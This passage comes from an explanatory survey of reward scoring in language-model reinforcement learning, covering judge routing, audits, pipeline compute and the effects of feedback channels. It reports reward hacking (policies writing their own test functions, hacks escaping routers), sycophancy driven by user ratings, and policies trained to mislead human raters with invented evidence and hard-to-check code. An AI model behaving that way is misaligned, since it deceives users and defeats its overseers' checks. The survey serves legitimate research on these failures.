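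*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a single judge and gives more of a fixed number of calls to answers whose scores vary more. Suppose two answers have score variances of 4 and 1, and ten calls are available. Five calls for each answer leave variances of 0.8 and 0.2 in their average scores, while eight calls for the first and two for the second make both variances 0.5. The uneven split makes the worst estimate more precise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the judge repeats on every call.

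### Choosing the scorer by task

Some teams route by type of task instead of by uncertainty. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model picks a scorer for each query from a library. If the library has no suitable scorer, the model searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialized reward model with up to 10 billion parameters, or writes a program that checks the answer. Each new scorer has to pass a test before it joins the library.

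To test the selection step alone, Feng and colleagues gave the system 400 prompts from RewardBench 2 and the records of 50 reward models.

| Method | Prompts scored correctly |
|---|---|
| Random reward model for each prompt | 78.4% |
| Best single reward model | 87.2% |
| Average of the top 2 | 87.4% |
| Average of the top 10 | 77.9% |
| Average of all 50 | 51.5% |
| Selection by GPT-4o | 88.2% |
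| Selection by GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Perfect selection | 93.5% |

Selection closed about half of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice, an improvement of 13 prompts out of 400. Averaging did badly as weaker models were added, and differences in scale between developers' models may have made this worse.

An 80-step training run with GPT-5 judging every answer used about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours, while the routed version used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours. Routing also gave slightly higher average benchmark scores. The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.7 with routing and 39.9 without it, and the one based on Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 with routing and 45.9 without it. But the policies trained with GPT-5 judging every answer scored higher on general conversation. GPT-5 also graded that test, so their lead may partly reflect its preferences.

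Routing by task works because the type of task is usually obvious from the prompt, and the policy can't easily obscure it. Routing doesn't help when the chosen scorer is wrong about a particular answer. The choice of scorer also relies on developers' descriptions of their own models, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge can be outdated or deliberately misleading.

### Answers that the fast model gets confidently wrong

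Uncertainty-based routing never sends the judge an answer that the reward model scores confidently, even when the score is wrong, and such errors can be common. If annotators favored long answers, many of the preferred answers in the training data are long, so a long, empty answer resembles them and gets a high score with low uncertainty. The ensemble experiments had the same problem with errors that all members shared.

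Training could make this worse. If a policy discovers two tricks and only one looks unfamiliar, the judge catches that one and removes its reward, while the other stays rewarded and becomes more common. Over many updates, training would then favor the tricks the router can't detect. This is an inference from how the method works, since Xu and colleagues didn't measure hacking over a long run.

Theory supports this worry. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) conclude that no monitor limited to the training record can detect when a pass-or-fail verifier accepts wrong answers, because the verifier rewards them the same as right ones. The panel research reached the same conclusion about shared errors. Routing gets around this limit by relying on the assumption that unfamiliar pairs are more often misjudged. Where that assumption fails, the errors can be detected only with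 outside evidence.

The obvious remedy is to audit some confident cases at random. Nobody seems to have tried this with a reward model and a reasoning judge, but two 2026 studies tested audits of answers that a weak verifier had accepted. Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to a rule. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer in which those two digits were correct. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction that lowered the probability of the wrong ones, 95.2% of answers were correct, close to the 97.2% they got by auditing everything.

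Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, got a less encouraging result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by defining its own test function. The full test suite served as the strong check. A passing answer earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5, and a hack caught by an audit −2.5. With random audits of a third of the passing answers, a hack earned on average

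$$0.67 \times 3.5 + 0.33 \times (-2.5) \approx 1.5$$

so cheating still paid better than failing honestly. Hacks made up about a quarter of rollouts at the start and 46 to 56% after 40 steps, about the same as the 53% without audits.

Li and colleagues got much better results by auditing whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing answers. GRPO gives a passing answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. These runs divide by the sample standard deviation, so a hack gets an advantage of +3.75 if it is the only pass among 16 rollouts, but +0.56 if it is one of 12 passes. Catching the lone hack therefore removes far more reinforcement. With the same penalties and a budget of a third of the passing answers, this order brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. It also needed about half as many audits in total, because the number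 of passing answers fell as the hacks disappeared. A budget of 20% also worked, but 10% did not.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. When a caught hack received the same 0.5 as an honest failure, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups. If all the passing answers in a group are hacks, giving them 0.5 makes every reward in the group equal, so the policy learns nothing from it. A reward of −2.5 is as far below 0.5 as the passing reward of 3.5 is above it, so it reverses the advantages and the update makes the hacks less likely.

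Random audits can also work if the correction is large enough. Dividing the correction by the probability of an audit gives the same average reward as a full audit, and this suppressed hacking in a second environment, an arithmetic puzzle. But a few very large corrections make the updates noisy, and the policy's final accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than when the groups with the fewest passes were audited. Moya and colleagues' success is consistent with this, since their theory requires the correction to outweigh the pressure toward hacks.

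Both studies used small models and a strong check that was assumed to be right, and Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps. A reasoning judge is less reliable than a test suite, so heavily penalizing the answers it rejects would sometimes punish good ones. A cautious way to apply the idea to reward models would be to audit the rollouts with the largest positive advantages, where a mistake does the most harm. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a related criterion for training with provisional labels. It first estimates which labels are reliable and keeps those, then uses its budget on the unreliable ones whose correction would change the advantages most. This method would still miss an incorrect label that looks reliable, just as the router misses a confident error.

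### Scoring everything cheaply and auditing a sample

Random audits can be useful even if they don't correct every hack, because they can also show that the reward model has stopped working. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to monitor a deployed system in which a cheap judge scores every case and a strong judge checks a sample. The cheap judge costs an eighth as much per call, so checking 5% of the cases brings the total to $0.125 + 0.05 = 17.5\%$ of the cost of using the strong judge on all of them. The sampling rate never falls below a fixed minimum, and it rises as evidence of a change builds up. That evidence can't come from the cheap judge's scores alone, because the cheap judge may miss the change that matters.

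An uncertainty-based router could use the same floor. In a DeepSeek-sized step with 3,840 pairs, auditing 1% takes about 38 judge calls. If the judge normally disagrees with the reward model on 15% of confident pairs, ten steps of audits would estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 25%. The team could then lower the threshold, retrain the reward model on the disputed pairs or stop the run.

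Large training runs already use audits to find hacks. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models trained to work as agents, the developers regularly examined completed attempts for new shortcuts and repaired the environments that allowed them. Separately, a grader that compared the attempts in each group set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the training code computed the advantages. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models, but that figure excludes any hacks that both the grader and the audits missed.

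## What scoring costs in training time and hardware

The number of judge calls indicates how much work scoring adds, but it doesn't determine how much longer training takes, because a pipeline can score finished rollouts while the policy is still generating others. This overlap avoids some or all of the delay. The judge still needs hardware, so a run can finish almost as quickly as one without a judge but use more than twice the GPU time.

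### The length of a training step

A training step has three stages. The policy generates the rollouts, the scorers score them, and the training code updates the policy. Let $G$, $S$ and $U$ be the times these stages take. If each stage waits for the one before it, the step takes

$$T_{\text{sequential}} = G + S + U$$

A judge that reads one answer at a time doesn't need the whole batch. If it has its own GPUs, it can start as soon as the first rollout is finished, which is called asynchronous scoring. With perfect overlap, the step takes

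$$T_{\text{overlapped}} = \max(G, S) + U$$

When scoring overlaps with generation, the two together take as long as the slower one, so a faster judge shortens the step only if scoring takes longer than generation.

Real pipelines fall somewhere in between. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HetRL*, a system that plans reinforcement learning on mixed hardware, estimate the time for tasks that run partly in parallel as

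$$\eta \max(G, S) + (1-\eta)(G + S)$$

where $\eta$ is 0 if the tasks run one after the other and 1 if they overlap completely. They use the formula for tasks such as running the reward model and the reference model, but $\eta$ also measures how well a pipeline overlaps generation with scoring.

### Step times with a rubric judge

Weng and colleagues timed the first 100 steps of training with four reward setups. The policy trained on 16 Nvidia H800 GPUs, and the judge that marked the rubrics and gave the overall grade ran on another 16.

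| Reward | Generation and scoring | Update and other work | Whole step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judge, after generation | 156 + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 80% |
| Same judge, during generation | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B judge, during generation | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 8% |

Perfect overlap with the first judge would take $\max(156, 247) + 160 = 407$ seconds, 42 fewer than the pipeline took. In He and colleagues' formula, $\eta$ is $(403 - 291)/(403 - 247) = 0.72$, so the pipeline achieved 72% of the possible saving. Part of the gap is probably unavoidable, because the judge can't start scoring until the first rollouts finish. A 44-second wait for a steady supply of rollouts would be enough to explain the 291 seconds (247 + 44).

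Scoring was the bottleneck here, so better scheduling could save at most those 42 seconds. Adding judge GPUs could save more. If scoring sped up in proportion to the number of GPUs, about 25 would cut it to 156 seconds, the same as generation, and a perfectly overlapped step would take 316 seconds.

The second judge came close to that on the same 16 GPUs. The two judges are similar in size, so the difference probably comes from how much text each one generates or how efficiently the serving software runs them. The faster judge was also less accurate on RewardBench 2. Weng and colleagues didn't compare policies trained with the two judges, so it's unclear whether saving 112 seconds per step is worth the lost accuracy.

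### Elapsed time and total compute

Elapsed time leaves out most of the extra GPU time the judge requires. A step scored only by rules used 16 GPUs for 313 seconds, or 1.4 GPU-hours. With the slower judge and overlap, 32 GPUs were reserved for 449 seconds, or 4.0 GPU-hours. The faster judge made the step only 8% longer than with rules alone, but still raised the total to 3.0 GPU-hours, more than twice the rules-only figure.

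These figures count the whole judge service towards one run. Weng and colleagues shared the service between runs, so they left it out of their totals, which ranged from 672 to 1,728 GPU-hours for the four policies they trained. If other runs fill the judge's idle time, a fairer estimate for the slower judge counts only the 247 seconds it works in each step, which gives 3.1 GPU-hours instead of 4.0. Even then, the judge more than doubles the compute. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judge similarly took half of the GPU-hours in their standard run.

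### Dividing a fixed number of GPUs

Weng and colleagues added hardware for the judge, but a team with a fixed number of GPUs has to take some away from generation and training, which can slow training. *StageBreaker* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on models that generate video, with judges that reason about each clip before scoring it. In the baseline, six GPUs generated the videos, then scored them, then updated the policy. In the asynchronous version, two GPUs only scored videos, while the other four generated them and updated the policy. Each step took 28 to 41% longer than in the baseline.

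In the step that Peng and colleagues traced in detail, the two scoring GPUs were busy only 36% of the time. The other four were idle for 13% of the step while they waited for the last scores. These idle periods wasted 30% of the available GPU time.

Reserving GPUs for scoring can slow training because those GPUs do nothing during the update. Suppose that six GPUs take 80 seconds to generate, 40 to score and 60 to update, or 180 in all when the stages run in turn. Reserving two for scoring leaves four for generation, which then takes 120 seconds. Scoring also takes 120 seconds, so the two stages can overlap fully. But the update now takes 90 seconds on four GPUs, which brings the step to 210. If every stage speeds up in proportion to its GPUs, no split can be faster than running the stages in turn on all six, because that keeps every GPU busy.

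Asynchronous scoring is therefore worthwhile when a team adds hardware, as Weng and colleagues did, or when it uses GPUs that would otherwise be idle. GPUs are usually idle for longer with language models than with video models. Videos all take about the same time to generate, but written answers vary greatly in length, and many GPUs may have little to do while the longest ones finish. Peng and colleagues' result is a reason for caution on small clusters, but it is weaker evidence about large language-model runs.

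### Why some scoring stays on the critical path

The last rollout to finish must be scored before the update. If scoring it takes $\ell$ seconds, the step takes at least $G + \ell + U$, however many judges are free. A judge that writes a 1,000-token verdict at 50 tokens a second adds 20 seconds, which extra GPUs don't remove.

The judge's load is also uneven. Short answers tend to finish together and form a queue, while the longest ones arrive later, a few at a time, and leave the judge almost idle. Judging only a few answers at a time is inefficient because a GPU must read the judge's weights from memory for every token the judge generates, and one reading can serve many verdicts at once. Peng and colleagues found that scoring each video as it arrived kept batches small. They made better use of the scoring GPUs by holding the videos back and judging them together.

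Finally, a rollout's advantage depends on the scores of its whole group, so one missing verdict holds up all 16 rollouts for that prompt. Many systems wait for the entire batch. Judges that compare rollouts also have to wait for more than one answer. The extra calls they need made training about six times slower in Liu and colleagues' pairwise runs.

Peng and colleagues found a way to begin the update before the scores arrive. In the policy gradient, each rollout contributes

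$$A_i \, \rho_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the ratio between the rollout's new and old probabilities. Only the advantage $A_i$ depends on the scorer, and it is a single number. The training code can therefore compute the rest of the expression early and multiply by $A_i$ later. Clipping complicates this, because the sign of the advantage determines which contributions are clipped. The code keeps two versions of each gradient, one for a positive advantage and one for a negative one, and discards the wrong one when the scores arrive.

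*StageBreaker* combines this method with two other changes. It avoids a repeated pass over each video during the update, and it gives the scoring GPUs other work when they would otherwise be idle. In the traced step, this raised the share of time the scoring GPUs were busy from 36% to 84%. Across the standard tests, training ran 1.19 to 1.32 times as fast as the baseline that runs the stages one after another.

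The method relies on gradients being small enough to store. Peng and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, so storing two gradients per video took little memory. In full training of a 7-billion-parameter language model, one gradient takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so storing two for each of 512 rollouts would take about 14 TB. For such a model, it is simpler to start computing gradients for the groups whose scores are complete and update the weights once the remaining scores have arrived.

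### When generation takes most of the time

Reasoning models take so long to write their answers that it is much easier to score answers during generation without slowing training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training of a fully open model family. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 servers with eight H100 GPUs each generated rollouts, and eight more servers trained the policy. In a representative run, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds, while the update took 125 seconds and ran at the same time as generation, so the training GPUs spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data.

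Scoring therefore had up to 1,000 seconds to finish and needed little of that time. Only about a fifth of the training prompts were general chat, which required a judge. The judge, Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched off, could generate at most 2,048 tokens, while the rollouts averaged more than 10,000. Averaged over all prompts, the judge generated at most about 400 tokens per rollout, or 4% of the policy's output. It also had to read the answers, but models read tokens much faster than they generate them.

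*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to build the same models. Generation accounted for 87% of the energy in the post-training stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Those stages took 96,561 GPU-hours, compared with 7,128 for the version that answers without long reasoning.

That second version is closer to an ordinary chat model, and pipelines need judges most for chat. Its answers were much shorter, and its whole reinforcement learning run processed 564 million tokens in the update, compared with 18.7 billion for the reasoning model. Short answers take less time to generate, which leaves less time to run a judge during generation. Weng and colleagues' policies generated a batch in only 156 seconds, so the 247 seconds of scoring could not finish in that time.

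A scorer can also make generation take longer. Groups with equal rewards provide no training signal, so the *Olmo 3* pipeline discards them and generates replacements until the batch is full. If a share $q$ of groups tie, the pipeline has to generate $1/(1-q)$ times as many groups, or twice as many when half of them tie. With 1,000 seconds of generation per batch, a fast judge with a coarse scale could take more time overall than a slower judge that separates the answers. However, the finer scores have to reflect real differences between answers, or the pipeline will save time but train on noise.

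### Separate servers, caching and smaller judges

Many large pipelines run their scorers as a separate service. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that runs all scoring on its own cluster, so scoring never competes with training and generation for GPUs or memory. The developers can add machines for a slow scorer without changing the training job. Reflection scales Beam's judges separately for the same reason. The service must be large enough to handle peak demand, so some of it sits idle the rest of the time.

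Renting a judge from another company avoids the idle hardware but usually comes with a limit on requests. At the 200 requests a minute that Xu and colleagues were allowed, one verdict for each of 512 rollouts would take about two and a half minutes. A rubric with ten criteria and an overall grade, each needing its own request, would take about 28 minutes.

Scorers can also run on older or cheaper GPUs than the policy. A scheduler tested by He and colleagues assigns each task in the pipeline to the GPUs that suit it. They ran it on 64 GPUs of three types. When all the GPUs were in one region and each step started only after the previous one finished, training was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with verl, a widely used training framework designed for identical GPUs. This gain comes from scheduling the whole pipeline, and the experiments don't show how much is due to scoring.

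When a judge model processes a text, the serving software can cache the intermediate results for each token and reuse them in any later call that begins with the same text. Suppose a prompt and answer take up 3,000 tokens and each of eleven judging questions takes 50. Without caching, the judge processes 33,550 tokens per rollout. With caching, it processes the prompt and answer only once, for a total of 3,550. The question has to come after the answer in the judge's input, because the cached results apply only to an identical beginning. Caching doesn't shorten the verdicts, so it helps most when the judge's inputs are long and its verdicts are short. The cache also takes up GPU memory.

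A smaller judge needs less compute both to process its input and to generate its output. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter image judge that writes a rubric before it scores. They then trained the same image-editing model once with this judge and once with an older 72-billion-parameter judge.

| Judge used for training | ImgEdit | GEdit-Bench, English | GEdit-Bench, Chinese |
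|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.30 | 8.20 | 8.19 |
| 72 billion parameters | 4.51 | 8.31 | 8.37 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4.52 | 8.33 | 8.34 |

The small judge did as well as the large one with an eighth of the parameters. Its scores also continued to distinguish between the images in each group for longer. After 300 steps, the spread of its scores had fallen by 15%, compared with 51% for the large judge. Bai and colleagues had about 48,000 annotated examples to train on, so a small model without such training might do much worse. A judge that writes a rubric for every image also generates more text than one that gives a score directly, so scoring time may not fall in proportion to the number of parameters.

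Judges can also use reasoning only for the most important questions. Weng and colleagues turned reasoning off for rubric criteria with a weight of 1 or 2 and saw no noticeable loss of reward quality in early trials.

### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

In the formulas above, the update waits for generation and scoring. Asynchronous training removes this wait too. The policy keeps generating rollouts for later steps while the training code updates the weights, which requires separate GPUs for the two tasks. The time per step then approaches

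$$T_{\text{asynchronous}} = \max(G, S, U)$$

If Weng and colleagues had given generation and the update 16 GPUs each, the step with the slower judge could have fallen from 449 seconds to about 247, and scoring would still have been the bottleneck.

*INTELLECT-3* (2025) explains that older systems start a batch of rollouts together and wait for the slowest one. It instead uses continuous batching, which keeps a constant number of rollouts in progress by starting a new one whenever one finishes. This saves a lot of compute when rollout lengths vary. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens in one measurement, with a limit of about 32,000, so waiting for the longest would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute.

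When a new version of the policy is ready, these systems replace the weights partway through rollouts. For Olmo 3, this made generation up to four times as fast on the same hardware without reducing accuracy. The Olmo developers also repeated the training run for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with an improved pipeline that included this method. The new run took 6 days instead of 15 and reached similar performance.

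When the weights are replaced mid-answer, the new model continues from stored intermediate results that the old weights produced. The French company Mistral accepts this mismatch in training its reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), and its weight updates take under five seconds. Mellum2 recomputes the stored results after each update, which takes extra work but keeps them consistent with the new weights.

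Outdated rollouts can also reduce accuracy, as He and colleagues warn, because they train the policy on answers it might no longer write. Asynchronous training also needs more memory, since generation and training each hold a copy of the policy. Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that small delays do little harm, but its pipeline also corrects for differences between the probabilities that its generation and training software assign to the same tokens.

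A slow judge makes the rollouts even older by the time the policy trains on them. If the weights change every 100 seconds and a verdict takes 250 seconds, the policy changes two or three times before a rollout is scored. An asynchronous pipeline with enough judge servers can maintain its speed despite this delay, so a team that monitors only the time per step could fail to notice that its rollouts are out of date.

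### Exact checks that take a long time

Comparing a number with a reference answer is nearly instant, but running a program against a test suite may take longer. Some test suites used for Olmo 3 include cases designed to catch inefficient programs, and the tests for a single program can take hundreds of megabytes, more than the team's own machines could handle. The developers sent these checks to AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs many small jobs in parallel, so the checks didn't hold up training.

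The delay depends mostly on how many tests run at once. Suppose each of 512 programs runs until a 10-second time limit. On 16 processor cores, the checks take 320 seconds, longer than Weng and colleagues' judge took. On 512 cloud functions, they take about 10 seconds plus startup time. The time limit can also add noise to a check that should be exact, because the verifier rejects a correct program if a busy machine slows it past the limit.

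### When a scorer fails to return a score

Even if only one judge call in a thousand fails, a step with 5,632 calls will have about six failures. The pipeline therefore needs a rule for what reward to give the affected rollouts.

Giving zero reward to rollouts whose scoring failed is simple but can distort training. If a good rollout gets zero because a server crashed, training discourages it, just as it does when a verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer. Random crashes mostly add noise. Timeouts are worse because long answers take longer to judge and so time out more often, which would teach the policy to write shorter answers even if they are no better.

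If a pipeline ignored failed reviews, the policy could learn to avoid bad scores by writing text that makes the judge return an unreadable verdict. Beam's pipeline prevents this by failing any rollout whose review fails.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* treats responses that can't be scored differently from infrastructure failures. A response that can't be scored gets a reward of zero, and the policy receives the error message in its next rollout. If the infrastructure fails, the pipeline tries again. This seems the better approach when the software can distinguish the two causes, although a timeout could have either cause. Weng and colleagues apply a similar rule to their code checks. Their pipeline retries a check that crashes or times out, and counts it as failed if it still doesn't finish.

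### Costs outside the final run

Some of the computation for scoring happens before training starts. Weng and colleagues used GPT-5 to write their rubrics, but they also tested an open model with 397 billion parameters. The open model took about six hours on 16 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, to write rubrics for 1,865 prompts, while GPT-5 took about ten minutes through OpenAI's service. At that rate, the open model would need about 670 GPU-hours to write rubrics for all 13,000 training prompts, as much as their least compute-intensive training run. A team can reuse the rubrics, so this computation matters less the more often it trains on the same prompts.

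Experiments usually use far more compute than the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that development, including tests of reward designs, generation strategies and training settings, accounted for 91 to 93% of the compute used on reinforcement learning for Olmo 3. The total was therefore 11 to 14 times the compute used by the final runs. If a team uses a compute-intensive judge in all of those experiments, the judge's compute grows by the same factor. Using a lighter judge during development would avoid most of that increase, but the policy may learn different habits from each judge, so settings that worked in the experiments may not suit the final run.

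## How the feedback channel changes what the model learns

A policy can learn different habits from two scorers even if both reward good answers, because training reinforces everything that sets high-scoring answers apart from the rest of their group. If the higher-scoring answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the policy learns to write that way too. The feedback channel, meaning the source of the reward, largely determines which of these side effects appear.

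### How fast a habit spreads

While training Beam, Reflection borrowed an idea from population genetics to predict which habits would spread. Take some behavior, such as ending an answer with a question, and let $\pi$ be the share of rollouts that show it (a fraction here, not the policy). Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of those rollouts. Each batch then changes the behavior's log-weight, a number that rises as the policy becomes more likely to produce it, by

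$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

The product $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe that measures how strongly one batch moves the policy. Common behaviors get larger updates because more rollouts push the policy toward them.

The other rollouts have an average advantage too, $\bar A'$. Let $g$ be the behavior's selective advantage, the number of within-group standard deviations by which rollouts with the behavior outscore those without it. Advantages average zero within a group, so

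$$\pi\bar A + (1-\pi)\bar A' = 0, \qquad \bar A - \bar A' = g$$

which gives $\bar A = (1-\pi)g$ and $\bar A' = -\pi g$. In the earlier group with 4 correct rollouts out of 16, the advantages were +1.73 and −0.58, so $g$ for being correct was 2.31.

Substituting these values, the log-weight of the behavior rises by $\kappa\eta g\pi(1-\pi)$ and the log-weight of its absence falls by the same amount. The log-odds $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ are the difference between the two, which explains the factor of 2 in Reflection's growth equation:

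$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Time $t$ is measured in batches. A behavior becomes more common if $g$ is positive, becomes less common if $g$ is negative and stays about as common if $g$ is near zero, regardless of whether the developers wanted the behavior.

The table shows the equation at work for an invented case with $\kappa\eta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$.

| Share of rollouts at the start | Rise in the first batch | Batches until half the rollouts show it |
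|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 points | 1,082 |
| 5% | 0.02 points | 248 |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 133 |
| 20% | 0.26 points | 65 |

A rare habit can therefore go unnoticed for most of a run and then spread quickly. By the same equation, a penalized habit declines slowly once it is rare. If a new penalty changes $g$ to −0.5 when half the rollouts show the habit, the share falls to 5% in 248 batches but takes another 833 to reach 1%.

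A reward can't reinforce a behavior that the policy never produces. Beam's starting policy rarely declined to answer a factual question, so before a reward could make declining more common, Reflection had to fine-tune the policy on examples in which two thirds of the responses were refusals to guess.

Reflection measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before training, and fitted $\kappa\eta$ on one completed run. With these values, the equation predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The team used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that suppressed rigid templates and unnecessary formatting.

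The equation describes one behavior at a time and holds $g$ fixed, although $g$ changes as the policy's answers change. Correct forecasts of direction test only the sign of $g$. They provide little evidence about the slow start in the table, which follows from assuming that rare behaviors get small updates.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Reflection used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of every rollout by $\kappa\eta$ times its advantage. The average reward then changes by the covariance between the rewards and these increases:

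$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\text{Cov}(r, A) = \kappa\eta\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. The reward rises quickly while the rollouts still differ and levels off as they become more similar.

The simpler alternative used only the ceiling, the reward the policy would earn if it always did as well as the best of several attempts. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the equation and 0.46 with the ceiling alone. If the relationship is linear, the equation accounted for about 62% of the variation and the ceiling for about 21%. All the runs came from one company, so another team would have to fit its own constant and check whether the equation holds for its training recipe.

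This equation isn't fully consistent with the one for behaviors. If every rollout's log-probability rose in proportion to its advantage, a behavior's log-odds would grow at a rate of $\kappa\eta g$ no matter how rare it was. The habit that starts at 1% in the table would then reach half the rollouts in about 92 batches instead of 1,082. The two equations agree about which behaviors grow but not about how fast, so a team that wants to know when a rare behavior will become visible should measure it during training.

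The starting policy also affected how fast the model learned. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its fine-tuning examples to be more concise and less formulaic. The policy's initial contest score did not change, but it then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

The spread of scores also explains why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, from the variance of its scores on answers the policy is likely to write:

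$$\text{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent rollouts for prompt $x$. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them. One reward model might score three answers 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and another might score them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their accuracy is identical, but the second has 1,600 times the variance.

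Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. For the two reward models above, this lower limit differs by a factor of about 12. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and can't grow quickly during training. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score.

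In theory, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This extreme case needs carefully constructed rewards and a simplified policy that stores a separate number for every possible answer. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general conclusion that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a policy better. In some of them, a reward model whose scores varied more trained a better policy than the true reward did.

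A reward model can tell good benchmark answers from terrible ones and still give all 16 rollouts in a group nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their comparison depends on how well each model separates the policy's own answers relative to the model's usual range of scores. Multiplying every score by 100 wouldn't change that separation. The best reward model for one policy can therefore make another learn slowly.

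GRPO's division by the standard deviation might seem to remove this disadvantage, since it stretches small differences to the usual size. Under the simple update above, true quality $q$ would rise at a rate of

$$\kappa\eta\,\text{Cov}(q, A) = \kappa\eta\,\rho\,\sigma_q$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of true quality in the group and $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and reward. The spread of the reward itself has dropped out. However, the division stretches noise too. If real differences between answers move a judge's scores by 0.1 and random variation between verdicts moves them by 0.3, $\rho$ is only 0.32. If the real differences move the scores by 0.3 as well, $\rho$ is 0.71 and the policy improves more than twice as fast. A scorer that barely separates answers therefore remains a slow teacher under GRPO unless its scores are very consistent.

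### User reactions

User reactions are plentiful, cost little to collect, and come from the people the model is meant to serve. But they record whether a user liked an answer, and users are more likely to like an answer that agrees with them than one that corrects them.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

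The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone.

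The growth equation shows how adding a useful reward can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than plain ones, so flattery becomes rarer. User ratings score flattering answers 0.3 higher. In a weighted sum, flattery is still discouraged as long as the ratings have less than two thirds of the weight of the primary reward. Above that, $g$ turns positive and training makes flattery more common. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

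OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, which is what one would expect from a model trained on users' approval. A test that uses the same feedback channel as the reward can't show that the channel is misleading. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

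Researchers at Meta reported a milder case in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by up to 28%. The reward model also reliably predicted how users would react to new models.

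But the policy found shortcuts to positive reactions, such as ending its answers with a loving goodbye. Han and colleagues concluded that developers have to balance the weight on user reactions carefully against the other rewards. Their result shows that reactions can work as a feedback channel, although a developer can't tell from a higher reaction rate how much of the increase came from more useful answers.

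### Human raters

Paid raters can follow instructions, compare answers and look for errors, so they should be harder to please with flattery. Their main limitation is time, and if they can't check whether an answer is correct, they reward answers that look correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a standard pipeline to train policies to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and the researchers compared these decisions with the correct labels.

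After training, people accepted more answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task. If half of all answers are wrong, a 24.1-point increase raises overall approval by about 12 points with no increase in correct answers.

The policies had learned to make errors harder to find. On the reading task, they invented or selectively quoted evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that passed the simple tests a person would try but was harder to read. Nobody had instructed them to deceive or trained them for that purpose, but persuasive wrong answers scored above the average of their groups, so training made such answers more common.

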